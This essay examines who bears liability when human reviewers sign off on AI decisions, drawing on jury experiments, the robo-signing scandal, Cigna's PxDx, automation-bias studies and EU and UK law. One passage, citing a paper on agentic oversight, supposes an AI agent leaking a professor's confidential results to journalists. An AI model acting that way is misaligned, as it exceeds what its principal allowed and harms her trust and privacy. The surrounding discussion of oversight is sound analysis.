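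Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. If nine in ten of a tool's warnings are false alarms, it is easier to see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. A reviewer therefore has good reason to want the developer's error rates on record before signing.

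Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters. In both versions, an AI flags a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concludes there is no bleeding. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) cautions that the experiment can't predict real verdicts, and that a second reading may not help if the AI misses the bleeding too.

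The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the 22-point difference is a rare measurement of something close to shield value, the protection a review gives against errors it does not catch. Suppose one scan in 10,000 leads to such a lawsuit, losing costs the hospital $1 million, and its chance of losing equals the share of jurors who find fault. Reading every scan twice would then save an average of $22 per scan, even if the second reading never caught anything. If a quick second reading cost $10, the hospital would profit from it without making any patient safer.

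### When the human and the machine both make mistakes

A reviewer who approves a bad output is usually the second to make a mistake, after the AI. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever had made it. When one made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine.

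The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that legislators should set the safety standards instead. The Tesla jury blamed the driver twice as much as the manufacturer, which fits their finding, though McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain that split. The punitive damages show that a jury can still be severe towards a company even when it assigns the company the smaller share of the blame.

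The people who oversee AI may not feel responsible themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed regardless of what the participant did.

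People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or six. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. People with one option could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. They held the developer no more responsible than the other groups did, so they had not shifted responsibility to the company.

The experiment measured how participants judged themselves after a crash with no real consequences. Still, a claims handler who can only approve or delay a draft is in much the same position as the group with one option. If outsiders blame such handlers but the handlers don't feel responsible, blame will do little to make them more careful, at least until one of them gets into trouble.

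### When the company escapes

Reviewers may take unfair blame, and their employers may still be liable. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for an AI error. One psychiatrist expected it to be the doctor, who is "still supposed to be overseeing it". The doctor may be liable, but *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that patients could also sue the hospital that employs the doctor. The hospital would usually be vicariously liable for any negligence.

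England's health service may soon provide an example. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, has received complaints about doctors misusing AI. The health service would normally pay any damages for a hospital doctor's negligence, but the doctor could lose their licence.

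A company is more likely to escape liability if the reviewer is not its employee, because English and American courts generally don't hold companies vicariously liable for independent contractors. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not vicariously liable for assaults by a self-employed doctor who had examined job applicants for the bank. Many American radiologists work for separate practices rather than for the hospital, although courts sometimes treat them as the hospital's agents. An insurer that wanted someone else to take the blame could therefore pay freelance adjusters to approve its AI's drafts. It would still have to pay valid claims under its policies, and a court might find that it had a non-delegable duty or had itself been careless, but it could point to the freelancers as other possible defendants.

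Developers benefit for the same reason. Tesla did not employ McGee, so his share of the blame reduced what Tesla had to pay. Uber's safety driver, however, worked for Uber, so blaming her would have done little to protect it from a civil claim.

An employer can't serve a criminal sentence for its employee, and it can't easily restore the career of someone whose name has been in the news. Even with vicarious liability, then, the company still has a person whose punishment may satisfy the public before anyone examines how the company designed the job.

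### Moving liability to the people who design the job

Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They object to laws that add a person to an AI system without ensuring that the person has all four. They want lawmakers to state the person's purpose and then regulate the person and the machine as one system.

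American railway rules require designers of automatic train-stopping systems to plan for operators who can absorb only so much information and have imperfect memories. The system must warn operators before they need to act, and explain what it did and why. The rules also limit displays to seven colours. A comparable rule for insurers might set a minimum time per claim, require the software to show the evidence for each refusal, and forbid managers from punishing a handler for overruling the software.

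That last protection matters because some reviewers face trouble whenever they disagree with the system. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. The company that makes it insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement. But as Crootof and her co-authors explain, a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, even if the score is high only because the patient has cancer and needs several prescriptions.

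Tschider would put more of the burden on developers. Under her proposal, they would have to make AI safe enough to work without human supervision. They could rely on a supervisor only if they had properly prepared that person for the job. Courts would refuse to enforce instructions and liability limits that contradict a product's label or marketing, so a company that sold "full self-driving" could not rely on a manual telling the driver to supervise. Injured people would also find it easier to prove that a design was defective. Tschider stops short of strict liability, but she would create a federal agency to set standards and investigate products before they hurt more people.

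Tschider's proposal would restore some of the developer's reason to prevent errors. In the earlier example, the developer could shift 40% of the blame to a careless handler, so preventing an error saved it only $12,000. If nobody had prepared the handler, her rule could raise that saving to the full $20,000. But it would also give developers less reason to require a human reviewer at all. Crootof and her co-authors seem willing to accept that, since they think other safeguards will sometimes work better than a person.

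### A person with something to lose

Removing all personal risk would also remove a reason to check the AI's decisions. A claims handler who could lose her job over a wrong refusal has a reason to stop one, and that reason may be stronger than any instruction in a manual. If the insurer pays for every mistake, she can approve everything without checking it, at no risk to herself.

A reviewer has to face less risk when she objects to a bad draft than when she approves it. Doctors who prescribe opioids often face more risk when they object. Records could help, and Sokol recommends that doctors write down why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a reason other than that the AI made it. A reviewer can use such a record to show that she thought about the decision, since someone who rubber-stamped it will have little to write.

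How the employer treats false alarms also matters. Suppose a second opinion on a draft costs the insurer $60, and a wrong refusal costs the family $20,000. A second opinion is then worth getting whenever the chance of an error is above 0.3%. If the handler would lose $1,000 for approving a wrong refusal, she will ask for help at that threshold only if an unnecessary request costs her less than about $3. If the insurer pays her by the number of claims she closes, each request may cost her much more than that.

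## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how the law tests it

People who risk punishment for a false signature may still sign without looking. In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender generally has to go to court to take a borrower's home. Judges there often decide these cases on paper, relying on an affidavit in which one of the lender's employees swears that they know the facts of the debt. Knowingly swearing a false affidavit is a crime, yet in 2010 it came out that employees of several large lenders had been signing thousands of affidavits a month with little knowledge of their contents. The practice became known as robo-signing.

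### Affidavits signed unread

The scandal began with Jeffrey Stephan, who ran the team that processed these documents at GMAC Mortgage. A lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, questioned him under oath. According to *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. He looked at the borrower's name, the due date and the amounts owed, and didn't know whether anything else in an affidavit was true. He didn't check that the exhibits were attached, and a notary certified his signature without watching him sign.

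Stephan also said that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, so he can't have spent that long on most of what he signed. In an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each. His pay did not depend on how many he signed, and he believed he was following GMAC's procedures. Evidently, a company can get signatures without proper review by giving one person too much to sign, even if it doesn't pay for speed. Spending ten minutes on each of 8,000 documents would have required about eight full-time employees.

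Other lenders worked in much the same way. An employee of OneWest Bank testified that she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), from the US housing department's Office of Inspector General, covers the five largest companies handling government-insured mortgages. It describes signers at Wells Fargo who mostly checked only that their names were typed correctly. Wells Fargo and Chase gave some employees the title of vice president solely so that they could sign. At Chase and Bank of America, some of the debts were unsupported or added up wrongly.

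The banks maintained that nobody had wrongly lost a home. In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, mostly in the form of help for borrowers. The settlement required signers to have personally reviewed reliable evidence of the default, and their employers to train them. It covered other abuses too, so the $25 billion is not the cost of the signatures alone. But eight salaries at GMAC would have cost far less, and the threat of liability still did not persuade the company to pay them.

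### Doctors who approved refusals in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurer's refusal to pay on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, a system called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses that justified it. The system marked mismatches for refusal, and a company doctor signed off on the refusals. Cigna had adopted PxDx, which did not need modern AI, more than a decade before ProPublica reported on it in 2023.

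Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 refusals took ten seconds. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

Properly reviewing a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former Cigna executives, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list of procedures it refused without careful review. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year, with only 5% of patients appealing, and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so rubber-stamping made it profitable to refuse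 claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

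Patients have sued, and in March 2025 Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let part of the case continue. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide, because its doctors used the system. Drozd replied that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

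The patients could not sue over PxDx unless Cigna had used it in their case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six lost standing on the remaining claims because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on them, and they had no evidence to the contrary. People harmed by a rubber-stamped decision may also not know that it was rubber-stamped. Another patient said he had learned of the practice only from ProPublica, although his refusal letter mentioned PxDx.

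By August 2026 two patients remained as plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five and a half years after the refusals that ProPublica counted.

### How often people catch AI errors

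Cigna's doctors and Stephan hardly looked at what they signed. A reviewer who does look may still miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people mostly cannot provide that oversight. He also thought the policies made things worse by giving officials an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show evidence that its proposed oversight works and then let the public review the plan.

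Experiments since then mostly support his pessimism. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI suggestions for mammograms, some of them wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had people choose job candidates with the help of a racially biased model. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) let people consult a chatbot on reasoning puzzles and secretly made some of its answers wrong.

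| Study | Reviewers and task | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, 2023 | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms | The most experienced were right 46% of the time, against 82% when the AI was right; the least experienced, 20% against 80% |
| Qazi, 2025 | 44 doctors, six written cases | Doctors given bad advice on three cases averaged 73% over all six, against 85% for those given only good advice |
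| Wilson, 2025 | 528 people, choosing job candidates | With severe bias, people followed the AI in up to 90% of cases |
| Shaw and Nave, 2026 | 1,372 people, reasoning puzzles | People who consulted the AI accepted 73% of wrong answers and overruled 20% |

These experiments differ from a claims department because people solving puzzles for a study have no licence to lose, and researchers usually plant far more errors than a good system makes. But the detection rates suggest that the 50% assumed for the insurer's specialist is optimistic. At an error rate of 1%, an hour's review costs $60 and covers errors that would cause $200 of loss. If the specialist catches only 20% of them, the review prevents $40 of loss, which is less than it costs even when everyone's savings are counted. The specialist has to catch at least 30% for the review to break even.

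Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 drafts the specialist reviews are wrong, and the specialist corrects 50 of them. If the specialist also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct drafts, that adds 99 errors, and the insurer ends up with 149 errors instead of 100.

### When people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They tended to gain from working together when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. A reviewer who is worse than the system at the whole task may have trouble telling which of its answers to reject.

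Breast screening is the most encouraging case. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group, according to results published in 2026.

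In Germany, Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women and found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

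Both studies compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. They show that AI can catch human errors, but they didn't measure how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors or test whether AI alone would have done as well.

### What changes the detection rate

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An insurance specialist who reviews eight drafts a day from a system with a 0.1% error rate will meet one error about every six months. The insurer's earlier figures kept the reviewers' detection rate at 50% even as the system improved, so they probably overstated the benefit of careful review.

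Better AI can also make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI assistance of varying quality. Those who believed they had the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

Reviewers tend to catch fewer errors when they have less time or when reporting an error makes more work for them. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the rate at which people corrected the AI fell by about 12 percentage points under a 30-second limit. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI labels on images. When people had to correct each error they reported, they accepted more wrong labels. People sceptical of AI caught more errors in that experiment, so it also matters whom the insurer hires.

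It probably helps reviewers to make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, as the German radiologists could. But an insurer whose specialists decide every claim from scratch saves nothing by using AI. It could instead hide the AI's draft on one claim in 20 and compare it with the specialist's decision, which would show how often the two disagree when neither has influenced the other.

Shaw and Nave also tested small payments for correct answers combined with immediate feedback, which raised the rate at which people overruled wrong answers by about 19 percentage points. People still accepted many of the AI's wrong answers. The feedback would be harder to reproduce in practice than the payments, since an insurer may not learn for years, if ever, that a refusal was wrong.

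### Reviewers who lose the skill

Some evidence suggests that working with AI makes people worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI in some colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the doctors were busier in the later period, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

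Beginners who use AI may never learn to catch its errors. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code. This adds to the problem of fewer trained juniors. A firm that wants its reviewers to stay useful may have to pay them to do some of the work by hand.

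### What counts as taking part in a decision

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a method from the theory of computation to classify human review. They treat the AI system as a program that may send queries to a person, and consider whether the person's answers can change the result.

In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the program's output through or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the program finishes its work and then gives the person one real choice, and the answer becomes the result. In an "involved interaction", the program repeatedly asks the person questions, and each answer affects what it does next. A driver using a route planner might accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or discuss stops and priorities while the program plans.

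A claims handler who can only approve a refusal or hold it back is monitoring. One who can choose to pay or refuse is taking an endpoint action. If the system asks her whether the pipe burst suddenly before it applies the policy's exclusions, she is involved throughout. A question counts only if different answers can lead to different results, so an insurer can't turn monitoring into involvement by asking her 20 questions and ignoring her answers. Proving that the insurer ignores them could require close study of the software.

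Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, but they note that the more often the person and the machine influence each other, the harder it is to say which of them caused an error. A court or customer that wants one person to hold responsible may therefore prefer an arrangement that gives that person less influence. The paper's argument is theoretical, and the German radiologists did well with an ordinary reading followed by an occasional objection, so frequent interaction may not always be necessary.

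### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make such decisions where a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but they must offer safeguards, usually including human intervention. The rule doesn't apply if a human makes the decision, which gives companies a reason to have someone sign off. European data protection authorities therefore said in guidance adopted in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough.

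In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this test to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

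In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the bank's employee had an endpoint action on paper but in practice was only monitoring. The judgment also means that a deployer's human reviewer may not protect the developer. If an outside company scores the insurer's claims for fraud and the handlers nearly always follow the score, Article 22 may apply to the scoring company. However, the agreement rate alone can't show whether a bank that follows a score 98% of the time is rubber-stamping it or has found that the score is usually right.

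Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

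None of these provisions sets a detection rate or a minimum time per case, and none applies yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not home-insurance claims, so the family with the burst pipe would have to rely on the GDPR.

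### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone). The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations on what qualifies.

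Under the Act, companies also no longer need consent or another special ground for most automated decisions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

This weakens the incentive to have a person rubber-stamp AI decisions. Under the old rule, a person's signature could make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful. A British home insurer can now openly let AI refuse claims and provide a human reviewer only for policyholders who object. That costs less than having someone sign every decision, and the reviewer has a specific complaint to investigate. Policyholders who never object get no human review, and Cigna's estimate suggests that they could be 95% of the total. A British health insurer still has much the same reason as before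 to claim that a person decided.

### Agents that act too often for sign-off

All these tests assume an identifiable decision for someone to review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles dozens of a professor's messages an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves each reply, but if she reads only a monthly summary, she may learn too late that it has been sending confidential results to journalists.

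They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and then inspect its logs and revise the rules. This is close to reviewing exceptions, but she is also responsible for choosing what counts as one. They think it could satisfy Article 14. It is less likely to satisfy Article 22, because someone who wrote a rule months earlier has hardly taken part in the refusal it produces.

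### Checks for a rubber stamp

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Courts and insurers can seldom observe that effect directly, but they can test whether the reviewer catches errors.

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. An insurer could slip ten wrong drafts into a specialist's queue and stop any that the specialist approves from reaching a policyholder. A careful specialist who catches half of all errors would find at least three of the ten about 95% of the time, while one who rubber-stamps drafts and catches only 2% would do so less than once in 1,000 tests. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep reviewers alert.

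A firm could cheat by planting obvious mistakes or warning its staff on the day of the test. It would be safer for the firm's liability insurer or regulator to choose the errors and base them on mistakes the system has made.

The time spent on each case is easier to measure. Stephan's rate of 400 documents a day was enough to show that he could not have reviewed them properly. But a long review time proves little, because a handler can leave a file open while doing something else, and a firm can disable the "approve" button for the first ten minutes. An auditor could check whether complicated claims take longer than simple ones. If every review ended just after the ten minutes were up, that would suggest handlers were waiting for the button instead of reading the claims.

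Override rates are easy to misread. A system with a 1% error rate makes 250 errors a year on the insurer's 25,000 disputed claims. A careful specialist would correct about 125 of them, and one who rubber-stamps the drafts would correct about five, so even careful review changes only about one draft in 200. A regulator that demanded a higher rate would get unnecessary changes, and a firm could produce any rate it liked by having staff alter a few words or reverse refusals worth $20. The auditor should therefore read samples of both the overrides and the approvals.

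Whether a reviewer can stop the process depends partly on what happened the last time someone tried. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about how notaries certified documents, and that managers told them to carry on. A written policy giving staff the power to object would not have revealed that. An auditor could ask when anyone halted the system, how long it stayed off and whether that person still works there. An unannounced drill would show whether the stop button works, but a firm could pass the drill and still punish an employee who used the button on a busy day.

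Written reasons were once good evidence of thought because they took effort to produce. An AI system can now write a different, plausible reason for each of a thousand approvals, in the handler's own style. The auditor can instead choose a few recent files and ask the handler to explain them. Few people remember every file, so the handler should be allowed to reread the evidence, but not her notes, her recorded reasons or the AI's draft. A handler who did the work should be able to reach the decision again and say what would have changed it. Bradbury's lawyer used a simpler version of this test when he asked Stephan what he had read before signing.

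## How the pressure can reverse as AI improves

Planting errors shows how many of the system's mistakes a reviewer catches, but not how many correct drafts she spoils. The specialist who corrected 50 drafts and spoiled 99 left the insurer with more wrong decisions than it would have had without her. Under Hand's test, a review that adds to the losses isn't a precaution. A policyholder harmed by one of the 99 could reasonably ask why the insurer let anyone change the draft.

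### When overruling the AI becomes the mistake

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces this reversal for American medicine, assuming a diagnostic system that demonstrably makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. At first, a doctor who relies on the system has to meet only the standard of an ordinary competent doctor. In states that apply the usual test of reasonable care, a hospital without the system soon looks careless unless the system is very expensive. States that still judge doctors by professional custom follow later, once most specialists use it.

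Cost is unlikely to delay this reversal for long. An early MRI scanner cost around $2 million, plus $1 million to install, yet failing to use one became malpractice in many cases because many patients could share the machine. Even a small clinic can send its scans to diagnostic software, which can run anywhere.

Once an AI system is the standard of care, doctors run less legal risk than before if they follow it and more if they overrule it. They must still reject an absurd diagnosis. But if the AI's diagnosis was wrong yet plausible, the patient will struggle to prove that the doctor should have rejected it.

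Suppose a radiologist feels sure that the AI is wrong about 20 scans, and she is right about 15 of them. Overruling it helps 15 patients and harms five. The five can sue her for departing from the standard of care, while the 15 may never know that she helped them. If she follows the AI, ten more patients are harmed, but she is much less likely to be sued.

In the Bernstein team's experiment, 72.9% of mock jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had found, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too, according to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. Telling jurors that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms cut the 72.9% figure to 48.8%. That defence gets weaker as the AI improves, because a radiologist can't blame false alarms if there are hardly any.

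### The skill that disappears

Froomkin and colleagues worry more about how anyone would notice the system's mistakes than about radiologists' jobs. Developers mostly train these systems on doctors' judgements. If hospitals then employ fewer doctors, new records will increasingly contain the AI's own diagnoses. If the AI made the same mistake every time, those records would contain no contrary cases to learn from. If AI also chose the treatment, similar patients would all get the same one, and nobody could see whether another worked better. Training AI to read images from new kinds of scanner would also require new judgements from specialists, who might no longer exist.

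This worry is weaker where hospitals record what eventually happened to the patient, since a biopsy result can show that the AI was wrong without a radiologist's help. The paper found such records uncommon in 2019.

They consider several remedies. A tax on diagnostic AI could fund a small corps of expert radiologists to audit it. A safe harbour could shield doctors from liability for overruling the AI unless they were grossly negligent. That would protect a radiologist who is right about 15 scans in 20, but also one who is right about only five. They prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, and to let courts decide what "meaningful" requires. They admit that this would be expensive and somewhat Luddite.

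### Does a better average create a duty?

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, replies that a better average is not enough. Under English law, the test is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and it may perform poorly for groups that were rare in its training data. She cites research in which machine-learning models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

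On her account, a duty to use an AI tool requires regulatory approval, enough information for doctors to judge the tool's limits, and endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool has to explain why, and unease alone is not a sufficient reason. A duty to follow a particular recommendation also requires that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it.

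Her point about individual doctors seems weaker than the rest because, as she explains herself, negligence law holds everyone to a common standard. The three conditions are more persuasive, but they would only delay the reversal, and official bodies would largely decide when it happens.

Test results alone are little help in predicting when the pressure might reverse. In a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model outperformed two emergency doctors at listing possible diagnoses for 76 real cases. Whatcott (2026), in *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*, objects that the experiment used only text and was based on old cases. Much stronger models than o1 now exist, but they don't resolve his objection, which is to the setting. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that what matters is how many doctors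 use AI. He expects the standard of care to change specialty by specialty, "in fits and starts".

### English lawyers accept half of the argument

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, has predicted that professionals will soon be liable for failing to use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *It will soon be negligent not to use AI*. He gave a 2024 speech to negligence lawyers titled *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*.

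In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement that supports him. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the test for negligence is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used AI for the task. The taskforce gives the example of a solicitor in a large commercial case who doesn't tell the client that AI could help review the documents. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes another of the statement's examples, a radiologist who ignores, for no logical reason, a system that is good at finding tumours.

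But under the statement, professionals are also likely to be negligent if they don't oversee the AI's output. It therefore suggests a duty to use AI and check it rather than defer to it, much like the standard that Froomkin and his co-authors prefer. Clyde & Co note that the duties to use AI and to check it are awkward to combine when the AI is more accurate than the person checking it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), though the taskforce says English judges have adopted its earlier statements. Apparently no court has yet held a professional negligent for working without AI. British medical defence organisations still tell doctors to treat AI as "just another tool" and to expect to be liable for its errors (Pye, *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*,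 2026).

### Taxis without a driver

For driverless taxis, the evidence has been good enough to remove the human altogether. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counted 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

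A safety driver would be hard to justify on these figures. If the driver earns $25 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, supervising a million miles costs about $1.7 million. Even a driver who prevented every injury crash would be worth that only if the average injury crash cost Waymo about $2.5 million.

The comparison comes from Waymo, but others have studied the crashes too. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own count and found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over about 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers.

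This evidence doesn't settle how the cars compare with human drivers on the rarest and worst crashes. About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Quartz (2026) also cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't cover driving there. Liability might also be slow to correct a problem there. If driverless cars entered closed lanes without hurting anyone, nobody would have an injury to sue over, but a regulator could still order the cars off the road.

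### Changing the law

A company that wants to remove its reviewers can also wait for the law to change, or lobby to change it. The effect on human sign-off depends on whom the new law protects.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish how the AI works and what it can't do. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output, so developers would have another reason to insist on a professional's signature, even if the professional checked the output hastily.

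Regulatory sandboxes, which suspend rules for approved experiments, more often remove the person who signs off. Utah's prescribing pilot is one. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total.

A liability cap weakens the incentive for careful review, even if the law contains no rules about review. At an error rate of 1%, careful review saves the insurer $120 per decision and costs $60. If a legislature capped damages at $10,000 per error, half of the actual loss, the saving would fall to $60 and only cover the cost of the review. The insurer would still gain $38.80 per decision from a rubber stamp. American doctors have lobbied for caps on malpractice damages for decades, and where those caps also protect a hospital that uses AI, they make it cheaper to replace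 doctors.

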